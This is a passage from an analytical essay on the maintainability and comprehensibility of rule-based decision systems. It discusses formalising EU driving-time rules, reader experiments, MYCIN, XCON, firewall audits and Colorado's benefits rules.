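Legality also remains decidable despite non-locality, because every driver's record is finite. Müller and Joosten observe that a driver who obeys the law never has more than two debts at once. A program that reads the record from the beginning therefore doesn't need to reread old weeks. It can carry forward the size and deadline of each debt, for every way the driver might have allocated her rests. The difficulty arises when an inspector has to start in the middle of the record.

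Joosten and Montoya García add that Article 6.1 is non-local too. If drivers can choose which week a long Sunday-night drive belongs to, the choice in one week can force the choice in the next, which can force the one after that. A fixed convention, such as always counting the drive in the week that starts on Monday, prevents this chain and also closes the gap.

### The same limit in different logics

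Müller and Joosten wanted a general program that could check a record against any law of this kind, so that engineers wouldn't have to write and validate a new program for every law and every reform. Such a program needs a formal language for the laws. They wanted this language to be *tractable*, so that checking a record is feasible, *expressive* enough to cover many different laws, and *natural*, meaning that a law written in it is short and readable enough for people to compare with the original law. These aims conflict, because checking tends to get slower as a language becomes more expressive.

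Engineers who verify hardware and software often use linear temporal logic (LTL), which has phrases such as "at the next minute" and "at some later minute" but none for adding up minutes. The direct way to write the 56-hour weekly limit is therefore to list every permitted pattern of driving minutes. If a week had six minutes and the limit were two, the list would have 22 patterns: one with no driving, six with one minute of driving and 15 with two. With twelve minutes and a limit of four, it would have 794. A real week has 10,080 minutes and a limit of 3,360, so the list would have more than 10²⁷⁸⁴ patterns, as mentioned earlier.

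However, the same logic allows a much shorter version. For a record of one week, the formula can forbid any sequence of 3,361 driving minutes, each later than the one before. This takes only a few thousand nested clauses, which would be tedious to read but which a computer could handle. The compensation rule is a better argument against LTL, because Joosten and Montoya García report a proof that any LTL version of Article 8.6 must be too long to read.

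Monadic second-order logic (MSO) can also refer to sets of minutes, which makes it much more concise. De Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues argue in *The Second Order Traffic Fine* that a fragment of this logic is enough to formalise European transport regulations. The logician Büchi showed how to turn any MSO sentence into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the record minute by minute and then accepts or rejects it.

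Running the automaton is quick, but it may be too large to build. In the worst case, its size grows like a tower of powers of two: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits. Longer sentences can require taller towers, and under standard assumptions no other general method avoids such growth. MSO therefore has no usable worst-case bound, although the automaton for a particular article may be small.

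Müller and Joosten propose the stopwatch automaton, a finite automaton with stopwatches that each run in some states and pause in others. A move from one state to another can depend on a stopwatch's reading and can reset it. For the 56-hour limit, one stopwatch runs only while the driver is driving. At the end of each week, the automaton checks that this stopwatch reads no more than 3,360 minutes and resets it.

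Checking Article 7 requires two stopwatches, one for driving since the last full break and one for the current break. Suppose a driver drives for 200 minutes, rests for 20 and drives for another 80. The break was too short to reset the driving stopwatch, so it reaches 280 minutes, which is above the limit of 270, and the machine rejects the record. To allow for split breaks, the machine also stores whether the driver has had a break of at least 15 minutes. If she had stopped after 70 minutes instead of 80 and then rested for 30, the two breaks would together have counted as a full break and reset the driving stopwatch.

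Müller and Joosten built a 12-state automaton in this way, article by article. It covers the regulation except for a few rules, such as those for vehicles with more than one driver. They also proved that stopwatch automata can express everything that MSO can about such records.

Their bound on the checking time is proportional to the length of the record and to the product of the stopwatches' ranges. With the regulation's actual limits, that product is about 6 × 10⁴⁰. They concede that this casts doubt on whether the method is tractable, and they prove that a general method with a much better bound is unlikely to exist.

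The product counts every combination of readings that the stopwatches could show. A program that follows one driver's record needs to consider only the combinations that record can produce, which should be far fewer. Müller and Joosten give no running times, so we can't tell from their paper how well the method would work in practice. Programs written for this one regulation already check records. Goel's *Legal aspects in road transport optimization in Europe* also presents a method that companies, drivers and enforcement agencies can use to check planned or completed schedules.

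The same weekly limit can therefore be written as an unmanageable list, a few thousand nested clauses or a single stopwatch. The law itself isn't necessarily too complex to check just because one formal version of it is enormous. Changing the formal language doesn't fix underspecification, though, so a translator who notices the Sunday-midnight gap still has to choose a week.

### What one regulation can show, and what has changed since

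The regulation shows that short numerical rules can leave real cases undecided. Even someone who knows the articles perfectly can't work out from them whether the Sunday driver broke the law. The rules can also have consequences that the regulation's drafters probably never considered. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim that rules keep people in charge, at least if the claim covers the law as well as the software.

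One regulation can't show how common such defects are elsewhere. The group chose a law in which many time limits interact, and made several of its examples deliberately extreme. The group also didn't estimate how many drivers have been wrongly fined because of these defects, so their practical importance is hard to judge.

Later amendments don't appear to have settled the Sunday-midnight question. In 2025, Guintchev and colleagues still used Article 6.1 as their main example of a problematic article. *EU rules for working in road transport*, an official European Union summary, still gives nine hours as the daily limit.

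Since 2020, drivers on international goods transport have been able to take two reduced weekly rests in a row under certain conditions. The official summary lists this as a difference between the EU rules and AETR, the agreement that applies in most other European countries. The debt example relies on the old ban on consecutive reduced rests, so it would need a new analysis for these drivers, but it still works for drivers not covered by the exception.

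Müller and Joosten published their automaton in 2023, but they based it on the older wording. It rejects every record with two consecutive reduced weekly rests, including those that the amendment permits. Someone would have to change the automaton to match the new law and then check that the change hadn't affected any other drivers.

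## Experiments with people who read and write rules

Anyone who updates a rule base after a change in the law first has to work out what its rules do. Researchers have measured how well people do this by showing them a few if-then rules and asking questions with known answers. In most of these experiments, an algorithm had derived the rules from data, or the researchers had written rules to resemble those an algorithm would derive. Reading such rules is much the same task as reading a caseworker's manual.

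### Layout and order

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared two ways of arranging rules. In a decision list, the rules are connected by "else if", so the first one that applies decides the case. In a decision set, each rule applies regardless of the others, so their order doesn't matter. The participants were 47 students on a data mining course at Stanford who already knew how "and", "or" and "if-then-else" work. Each saw either a set of 12 rules or a list of 11, both learned from the same medical records.

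Students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a patient's symptoms were enough to be certain of a diagnosis. Those with the decision set got 97% right and took 28 seconds per question, while those with the list got 82% right and took 36 seconds. Guessing alone would score 50%, so if the students guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 94% of the answers with the set and 64% with the list.

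Two harder questions asked the students to describe, in plain language, all the patients whom the rules would diagnose with a particular disease. This comes closer to testing global understanding, because the description has to cover every possible patient. The descriptions were right 81% of the time for the decision set but only 17% of the time for the list.

Students who read the list often forgot that a rule applies only if every rule above it fails. In one of Lakkaraju and colleagues' examples, the third rule diagnoses diabetes in people aged 60 or over with a certain body mass index. It doesn't apply to anyone at risk of depression, because the second rule already covers them, but a reader can't tell this from the third rule alone. Someone who read only the heating supplement's savings rule would make the same mistake about Ada.

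The two groups read different rules, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Rules in a decision set can also overlap or leave a patient out, a drawback that these questions barely tested. The program then needs a tie-break or a default diagnosis. This happened in 14% to 22% of cases across Lakkaraju and colleagues' three datasets.

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared more formats in an earlier experiment on credit-scoring decisions, reported in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*. People preferred decision tables, which set out conditions and outcomes in a grid, and answered more accurately with them than with the other formats. With larger models, people answered more slowly, made more mistakes and were less confident, though these effects were weaker in parts of the study.

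*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) asked graduate students in machine learning to answer what-if questions and identify high-risk groups. Decision trees did well, and the students found them at least as easy to interpret as the alternatives. These experiments show that people can understand the same kind of decision much better in one layout than in another, though they don't establish one best format.

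### More rules and more new terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the size of the rule set. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and divided them among six experiments. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. For example, a rule might list the foods an alien wants when it is calm, or when it is nodding and the weather is sunny.

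Participants did three tasks:

- **Simulation:** choose a meal or medicine that fits the rules.
- **Verification:** check whether a suggested meal or medicine fits.
- **Counterfactual:** work out whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

The experiments on size used rule sets of two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about a second to the average time for a correct response. By the researchers' strict statistical standard, this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. The paper's text identifies it as the food setting, but the published figures fit the medical one.

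People slowed down much more when a rule set defined new terms for combinations of conditions and then used those terms in later rules. Each additional combination added about six seconds. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions every time. Lage and colleagues had expected the terms to help, because a reader can remember one term instead of several conditions.

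"Pensioner" in the heating supplement is a term of this kind. These results suggest that a caseworker might decide Ada's case faster if the award rule said "66 or older". But if a hundred rules stated the age this way and the pension age rose to 67, a maintainer would have to change all hundred instead of just the definition of "pensioner". Rules that are easier to apply to a single case can therefore be harder to correct, and the experiment measured only how easy they were to apply.

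Neither the number of lines nor the number of new terms significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), found that accuracy fell slightly as the rules got longer but, oddly, rose slightly with more new terms. The effect on accuracy is therefore less certain than the effect on time.

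The kind of question made a clearer difference. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for simulation. This is surprising because guessing gives a 50% chance on a yes-or-no counterfactual question and a much smaller chance of ticking the right boxes in a simulation. When Ben tried to work out whether giving away half his savings would get him the supplement, he faced a counterfactual question, which is harder than predicting what the rules do with his present file.

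The technical report *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage and colleagues, 2019) included only 367 of its 900 recruits in the analysis. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, which they had two attempts to pass. Lage and colleagues say that many recruits were rushing through to get paid, but also acknowledge that the tasks were hard for people without training. The results therefore describe people who could already follow simple logical rules, a group that may not include everyone who gets a letter from a benefits office.

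### Feeling that one understands

Someone can find a rule convincing without being able to predict what it does. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2018) studied plausibility separately by showing people pairs of rules and asking which was more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a long rule that covered about the same number of cases. For instance, one rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, and the other by its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

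The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. People tended to prefer the longer rule when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities (correlations of 0.37 and 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). For rules about films and traffic accidents, length made no clear difference. The two rules in most pairs were about equally accurate, so the longer one didn't deserve more trust.

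Part of the preference may come from misreading "and". A grant for "pensioners and students" is open to anyone in either group, while a rule that an applicant "is a pensioner and has a low income" covers only people who meet both conditions. Adding a condition to such a rule with "and" can never bring in more people, but a reader who takes the word in its first sense will think it does.

To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a second group extra screening questions that people could answer only if they understood the logical "and". The share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules, and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Among those who passed, the preference for longer city rules disappeared. The preference for longer mushroom rules fell only to 0.28, so misreading can't fully explain it. The extra questions may also have removed careless participants,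 who could differ from the rest in other ways.

Familiarity with the subject also affects how understandable a rule set seems. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models more understandable for labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know, but preferred smaller ones for contact lenses, which they knew less about. In a study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected some rules as too short. An expert may reasonably want to see all the factors she would consider herself, but this preference doesn't show that longer rules help her predict the program's decisions better.

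People's confidence and their ratings of difficulty are still some guide to how well they perform. In Huysmans and colleagues' experiment, confidence and accuracy both fell as the models grew. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people rated longer rule sets as harder to use and were also slower with them. Lage and colleagues warn that the ratings and times may agree partly because of how people were paid, since those who finished sooner earned more per hour. Lakkaraju and colleagues recorded accuracy, time and word counts but not confidence, so we can't tell whether the students who misdescribed the decision list knew that they were struggling.

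People who design rule formats can also be too optimistic about their readers. *Law to Binary Tree*, a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022), claims that legal experts can easily understand and produce its yes-or-no trees. It supports this with a worked example about wills rather than a test with legal experts.

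### Three people encode the same copyright law

Two competent people may turn the same law into different rules. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia each translated parts of the Copyright Act into a formal rule language. In the first week, they encoded four sections on when people may use a work without permission, for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They had up to seven and a half hours and could not talk to one another. On average, their encodings were 4.27% similar.

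The second week began with a two-hour meeting, where the three agreed on the key legal terms and how to write each one in code. They then worked alone again, on three other sections of the Act. This time the average similarity was 57.64%.

The first figure, 96%, measures differences in the text of the three programs, not in their decisions. Two programs can look very different and still make the same decisions, as the two versions of the rule about linked claimants did. If one coder writes "work_is_published" and another writes "publication_of_work", the text differs, but a judge would see no difference. The improvement is hard to attribute to the meeting alone, because the second week used different sections and the coders had already had a week's practice. With only three participants, one person's habits could also strongly affect the average.

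Some of the remaining differences were about what the law means, because it contained vague words, sentences with two possible readings, and lists that might or might not be complete. The shared vocabulary did not settle these questions. A coder can often settle them by consulting definitions or court decisions, but the coders had been told not to encode those. Other questions depend on the facts of a future case, so nobody can settle them in advance.

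This matters more for a large statute because one person can't encode it quickly. Anecdotal reports suggest that a proficient coder manages four or five pages of legal text a day. At that rate, 1,000 pages would take 200 to 250 working days, not counting checking. An agency would have to divide the work, and each coder's rules would have to fit the terms and interpretations the others chose.

### Confident translators

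Even when lawyers and programmers work together, each group may misunderstand what the other needs to know. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) studied how law and computer science students turn law into software. The Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion that the divide between the two disciplines makes this work "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions".

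Most of the students were nevertheless confident in their literal translations of the law and agreed that people could use the code for legal advice. A coder's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the code is right. Coders get immediate feedback if they leave out a bracket, but not if they misread a statute. For example, a program that assigns every Sunday-night drive to the week starting on Monday will run without errors, and its coder may never notice that the driving-time regulation left the choice open.

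### From ten rules to ten thousand

The reading experiments used very small sets of rules compared with XCON, which had nearly 10,000. Lage and colleagues showed participants at most ten lines, Lakkaraju and colleagues showed students at most 12 rules, and Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants two rules at a time.

The data cover only two to ten lines, so we can't use them to predict how long people would take to answer questions about a much larger system. If the trend of about one extra second per rule continued, a question about 10,000 rules would take roughly three hours. This estimate assumes that the reader scans every rule, and that the thousandth rule takes no longer than the tenth. A caseworker with a search box would skip nearly all of the rules and might finish in a minute. But if the decision depended on a chain of 20 rules in different parts of the system, she might never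 find them all.

The experiments also left out some of the work that large rule bases require. The participants had every relevant rule and definition in front of them, so they never had to find out which rules mattered. The longest chain in Lage and colleagues' experiments had two links, from an observation to a new term and from that term to a recommendation. Their counterfactual questions changed a fact about the alien rather than a rule, so none of these reading experiments tested whether people could correct the rules.

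A reader who gets 97% of questions right will still make about 30 mistakes in 1,000. Professional maintainers may do better. Lage and colleagues' participants spent an average of 19 minutes on the experiment, whereas a maintainer may have worked on the same rules for ten years and can run test cases whenever she is unsure. Experience and tools could offset much of the difficulty that added size causes, but experiments with beginners can't measure how much.

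An experiment at the scale of a real agency would need people who maintain rule bases for a living, weeks for them to learn an unfamiliar one, and their usual search and testing tools. The researchers could build versions with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rules, but they would have to vary the length of the chains separately to tell which of the two caused the mistakes. Participants would predict individual decisions, look for conflicts, and make amendments. Before seeing any results, they would state how sure they were and which groups of applicants each amendment would affect. The researchers could then compare confidence with accuracy.

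If a participant's amendment accidentally affected one applicant in 1,000, a random sample of 300 applicants would miss the mistake about 74% of the time. To score the amendments reliably, the researchers would therefore need a solver to search for affected applicants, or a rule base simple enough for them to check every kind of case. To test the weak form of the claim that rules keep people in charge, they would also have to give a second group the same tasks with a learned model.

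## Long-run studies of large rule bases

The closest substitute for such an experiment is the experience of people who built large rule bases and then had to explain or amend them for years. They had no control groups, but they worked with hundreds or thousands of rules and often knew them well.

### Teaching medicine from MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program with about 500 rules on bacterial infections, could display the rules behind its questions. When it prompted a doctor for a fact about a patient, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that required the fact. Typing "WHY" again displayed the rule that depended on the first rule's conclusion, and so on. The rules therefore looked like good teaching material, and a second program, GUIDON, used them to teach medical students.

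In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey reports that MYCIN's explanations could do little for students. A student could see which rules MYCIN used, but nobody had recorded why the rules were correct or why the program tried them in a particular order.

One of his examples is rule 535, the alcoholic rule. It has five conditions:

1. The infection that requires therapy is meningitis.
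2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, MYCIN records two bacteria as possible causes, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* with a weight of 0.3 and *E. coli* with a weight of 0.2.

The order of a rule's conditions affected which questions MYCIN asked, although order makes no logical difference when conditions are joined by "and". MYCIN used backward chaining, so it tried to establish each condition in turn and questioned the doctor as it went. The first three conditions made it find out whether the patient had meningitis, and then whether the meningitis was bacterial, before it considered particular bacteria. The fourth condition tested the patient's age, so for a ten-year-old the rule failed before MYCIN asked about alcohol.

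Only the fifth condition is the medical evidence the rule is about. When Clancey set aside the conditions that provide context or screen out pointless questions, the vast majority of MYCIN's rules had just one condition left. A rule's text doesn't show which conditions are which, so a maintainer who sorted them alphabetically could spoil the interview without changing the logic.

The order of the rules, by contrast, was arbitrary. MYCIN tried them by number, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcohol before steroids because the steroids rule had a later number, 543. Someone reading a printout could not tell that the order within a rule was deliberate but the order of the rules was not.

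Rule 535 also leaves out the medical reasons behind it. An alcoholic may breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria to the lungs. The blood then carries the bacteria to the membranes around the brain, where they can grow because the patient's defences are weak. Even the rule's weight of 0.3 is not a simple probability, because such weights also reflected how important it was to consider the organism when choosing a treatment.

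A missing reason matters most when someone has to decide whether to make an exception. Another rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to decide whether to break the rule when the infection might kill the child. The rule writers may not have found such reasons easy to write down. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively.

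These gaps also made the rules hard to amend. Clancey and a colleague reorganised them into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which recorded the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules' conditions were for. Some terms had also changed meaning. "Significant" had come to cover both evidence of an infection and a laboratory sample free of contamination. The program still gave the right answers, but a maintainer who relied on either meaning alone could write a wrong rule.

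A decade later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled how the team had come to reject one of the main advantages claimed for rule-based design, that rules are modular and people can change them independently. They began to treat the rule base as a whole that someone had to design and maintain.

He had also become less optimistic about his own remedy. He now thought that terms inevitably shift in meaning as people revise a system, however carefully they organise it. Making a hidden strategy explicit also has drawbacks. NEOMYCIN had a general instruction to ask broad questions before narrow ones. Specifying exactly when this is sensible would require more facts, such as how rare a symptom is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and the program might then fail to use the instruction in cases where it would have helped.

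Clancey analyzed only one system, which he had worked on himself, and he judged its teaching value by examining the rules, without measuring what students learned. But anyone can check his point about rule 535 by swapping two of its lines. The case provides less evidence about maintenance over many years, because MYCIN was a research program that never went into routine hospital use.

### XCON's 6,200 rules

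DEC's manufacturing staff used XCON regularly from January 1980. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the program, which he called R1, took a customer's order for a Vax computer and worked out which parts were missing or needed replacing. It then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95% to 98%. If that range held throughout, it got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong.

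XCON began with fewer than 1,000 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 over seven years and that about half of the rules changed every year. Later counts differ. Wright (1993) mentions estimates of up to 6,000, while Brachman and Levesque put the figure near 10,000. Wright also gives a slightly lower rate of change, 40% to 50% of the product knowledge each year. He considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the system's most serious drawback.

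Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. Even if the maintainers got 99% of these changes right, they would introduce 31 mistakes a year. Much of the work was unavoidable, because a company that keeps bringing out new hardware has to keep changing the rules for assembling it. A conventional program for the same job would also have needed constant revision.

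Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. People can therefore lose some control over a system, in that they become less able to correct it, while its results remain good. A manager who looked only at the share of orders configured correctly might not have noticed the problem.

### How one new rule changes what others do

An invented example, much simpler than anything in XCON, shows why amendments get harder. Suppose a configuration program has two rules:

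- **Placement rule:** if a part has no place and a slot is free, put the part in the slot.
- **Cabinet rule:** if a part has no place and no slot is free, add another cabinet to the order.

A customer orders a disk drive and a network card in a cabinet with two slots. Both parts fit, so the cabinet rule never applies. Then an engineer who has heard about overheating disk drives adds a third rule:

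- **Fan rule:** if the order has a disk drive and no fan, add a fan to the order.

The same order now has three parts for two slots, so the cabinet rule applies and the customer pays for a second cabinet. The fan rule doesn't mention slots, cabinets or network cards, and nobody edited the other two rules. Those two rules behave differently because all three read and change the same list of parts. In a larger rule base, the second cabinet might need its own power supply, which might need another cable, and so on through rules that other people wrote.

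To foresee this, the engineer would have to find every rule that could react to an extra part, and then every rule that could react to what those rules do. Searching the rule base for "fan" would find nothing, because the cabinet rule refers only to "a part".

*A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development* lists the difficulties that programmers of large rule-based applications share: rules apply when they shouldn't, rules fire in the wrong order, and changes are awkward to make. It traces them all to how the rule languages control which rule runs next and how well programmers understand that control. This explanation fits the heating supplement, where Ada lost her money because two rules were swapped, but not the fan, where the customer gets a second cabinet whatever order the rules fire in. Better control over firing order would therefore have helped XCON's maintainers with only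 some of their problems.

DEC developed a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and began rewriting XCON in it. Programmers had to assign each rule to a named step, such as proposing possible actions, rejecting the worse ones, or carrying out the one that remained. A reader could then see each rule's purpose, which Clancey had found missing from MYCIN. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version in 1987, while DEC was still writing it, so they could evaluate only its potential. Their assessment is evidence that DEC thought the old structure was worth replacing, but it doesn't show whether the new one would stay easy to change after seven years of amendments.

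A different approach, Ripple Down Rules, restricts where a new rule can have any effect. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that users of earlier methods gave little thought to maintenance because they expected to produce a complete model at the start. Users of Ripple Down Rules expect the model to be wrong and correct it case by case.

Suppose the system awards Ada the heating supplement and an official decides that this is a mistake. The official attaches an exception to the award rule that refuses applicants with savings above £16,000. The system considers the exception only for applicants who would otherwise get the award under that rule, so it can't affect anyone else. The system also stores Ada's case as the reason for the exception, so whoever adds the next exception can check that Ada still gets the same result.

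This gives the maintainer much better control over a single correction. But if five rules can lead to payment, she may have to attach the savings limit to each of them.

### Cyc and the problem of which projects left records

Cyc is probably the largest rule base that people have written by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense, by writing down facts so obvious that no encyclopaedia includes them, such as that people stay dead after they die. His staff continued for decades, and by their count Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements, both facts and rules.

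Cyc's builders gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into "microtheories", each of which has to be consistent only within itself. Vampires can exist in a microtheory about Dracula but not in another. This makes additions easier, because an author has to avoid contradicting only the statements in the relevant microtheory. But the author also has to choose the right one, and the answer to a question that draws on several depends on how they are connected.

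Lenat presented Cyc's ability to show its reasoning step by step as a major advantage over learned models, but this concerns local rather than global understanding. Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos consider Cyc a failure because so much manual work still hadn't produced common sense. Their objection is to Cyc's coverage, and people can fully understand a system that covers too little. Neither argument is evidence of how often a new statement had effects that its author didn't intend. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the company that owns Cyc keeps most of it private and stopped offering its free public version in 2017.

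The surviving accounts may also be unrepresentative. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. The system turned astronomers' descriptions of their observing programmes into the detailed parameters needed to schedule the telescope. Projects that became unmanageable before launch left no record of long-term maintenance, which biases the surviving accounts towards systems that were easier to manage. On the other hand, people have little reason to write a paper about maintaining a rule base that causes no trouble.

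### How a firewall rule can silently stop working

Firewalls are better suited to comparing rule bases of different sizes because so many organisations have one. A firewall sits between networks and decides which traffic to let through. Many go through their rules from the top and obey the first one that matches. For example:

1. Allow office computers to reach any server.
2. Block office computers from reaching the payroll server.
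3. Block everything else.

The second rule has no effect, because the first already allows all the traffic the second would block. Engineers call this shadowing. It can happen when the payroll rule starts at the top and somebody dealing with an urgent complaint adds the broad rule above it. The office staff can reach everything they need, so nobody complains, and an inspector reading the rules will still see the payroll rule.

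Counting how often each rule has matched may not reveal the mistake. The payroll rule has never matched, but a sound rule against a rare kind of attack might not have either. Deleting the payroll rule would change nothing today. But if somebody later narrowed the first rule to the mail server and replaced the third with a more permissive one, the company would need the payroll block and no longer have it.

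### Wool's two audits

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules because the rules would be useful to an attacker. Avishai Wool had access to them because he led the development of a commercial program that analyses them. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), he examined 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. They ranged from five to 2,671 rules, with an average of 144.

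He looked for 12 kinds of error, such as letting any type of traffic in from outside or letting people manage the firewall over an unencrypted connection. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half the rule sets. Almost 80% of the firewalls had both of the errors just mentioned, and only one had fewer than two errors.

Wool measured complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of named objects they refer to (such as groups of computers), and the number of pairs of network connections between which traffic could pass. The average score was 1,121, and all the firewalls with three errors or fewer scored under 100. However, two of the firewalls that scored under 100 had at least six errors.

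The second audit was larger. Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, covered 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 for Check Point firewalls and 30 for Cisco's PIX. He replaced the list of errors with 36 kinds that could occur in either product. He also changed the measure of complexity, because he felt that the old one gave too little weight to network connections, which he called interfaces. The new measure for Check Point firewalls was:

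complexity = (rules × interfaces) + objects

For Cisco firewalls, the score was the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard text. A Check Point firewall with the median number of rules (79), interfaces (4) and objects (572) would score 79 × 4 + 572 = 888.

The results were again poor. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and 42% let in Microsoft file-sharing traffic, which several internet worms had used to spread. The number of errors rose with complexity roughly as follows:

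errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

This predicts about 14 of the 36 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and about 22 at 10,000. Wool concluded that administrators apparently cannot manage complex rule sets effectively.

### Whether size caused the errors

Both audits found more errors in more complex rule sets, but this doesn't show that people understood those sets less well. Wool counted each kind of error at most once per rule set, however many rules contained it, so a longer set had more chances to include each kind. If every rule had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular error, a set of 100 rules would have about a 10% chance of containing that error, and a set of 1,000 rules would have about a 63% chance. The count would rise with size even if administrators were just as careful and understood every rule equally well.

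The larger rule set is more dangerous for its owner under either explanation, because an attacker needs only one way in. But the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people lose track of how rules interact, they need simpler structures or better analysis, whereas if they only make occasional slips, checking each rule separately would catch most of them.

Size was also hard to separate from age and the number of administrators. In the first audit, firewalls on expensive Sun computers tended to have more errors. Wool had expected fewer, because their owners could probably afford better administrators. He thought the likely reasons were their longer histories, greater complexity and larger number of administrators. An audit of finished rule sets can't show which of these causes the errors, because they occur together. Researchers would need to follow the same rule sets over time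 and record who changed what.

Some of the errors did not come from misunderstanding. An administrator who allows all traffic under pressure from a director may know exactly what her rule does. The audits also relied on guesses about what a rule was for. A rule set doesn't identify which machines are web servers, so Wool counted it as an error if web traffic from outside could reach more than 256 addresses, reasoning that few networks have hundreds of web servers. Neither list of errors included shadowed rules, so a firewall could pass every test and still have a payroll rule that has no effect.

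The firewalls were also not a random sample. They belonged to organisations willing to pay for an audit, and Wool acknowledges that this could bias the sample towards complex and badly configured firewalls. He also cofounded AlgoSec, which sold the software, so he had a commercial interest in the problem. His defence is that colleagues in the industry had the same impression, and that worms spread widely even though a well-configured firewall would have stopped them.

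His complexity scores were a practical choice too, and he didn't test them on people. *Towards Quantification of Firewall Policy Complexity* proposes user studies to find out what makes a policy seem complex, such as more rules, more conflicts between them, or a less modular structure. Two rule sets with the same score could differ greatly in conflicts and modularity.

The data are more than 20 years old, and companies can now buy better tools that automatically find shadowed and overly broad rules. The two audits give mixed evidence on how much tools help. In the first, firewalls running version 4.1 or later of Check Point's software averaged 7.17 errors, compared with 9.63 for earlier versions. Wool attributed this to safer default settings, which removed some errors without administrators having to understand anything new. The second audit counted only errors in rules that administrators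 had written themselves, and newer versions made no significant difference.

Wool advised companies to keep each firewall simple by installing a separate one for each new network instead of adding rules to the main one. This reduces the number of rules any one administrator has to read. But traffic between two of the company's networks may then have to pass through two firewalls, and finding out why it doesn't arrive means reading both rule sets, which may have different owners.

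## Official inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

Wool could count the mistakes in a firewall, but he usually had to guess how they got there. An official inquiry can often find out, because it can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote or approved the rules. But governments hold inquiries only when something has gone wrong, so inquiries are good evidence of how people lose control of rules but almost no evidence of how often this happens.

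### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

In September 2004, Colorado began using a single computer system to decide who was entitled to medical cover, food stamps and cash assistance. Programmers had translated the federal and state rules for these benefits into code. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron reports that more than 900 incorrect rules got into the system between its launch and April 2007. Her evidence includes the release notes for the system's decision tables.

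One of these rules refused Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer. It applied income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another had caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, although no law made this relevant. Citron reports hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in total. The rules did not cause all of them, since state auditors also found that county caseworkers had entered wrong data.

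A coded rule can omit part of the law and still look correct. Federal law at the time limited most unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps in any three years, but it exempted some of them, including pregnant women and people medically unfit for work. A programmer who codes only the limit gets this rule: "if the applicant is an unemployed adult without children and has had three months of food stamps, stop payment". It gives the right answer for everyone who isn't exempt. A solver that searches the rule base for conflicts won't find the omission, because a missing exemption can't conflict with anything. Somebody has to compare the rule with the statute to find it.

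Citron was also concerned that programmers were making law. An American agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a draft and invite comments. When a programmer misreads a statute, the misreading becomes a new rule without either step, and the caseworkers who apply it may not know it is new. She recommended that agencies publish their code and test it on cases that independent experts devise.

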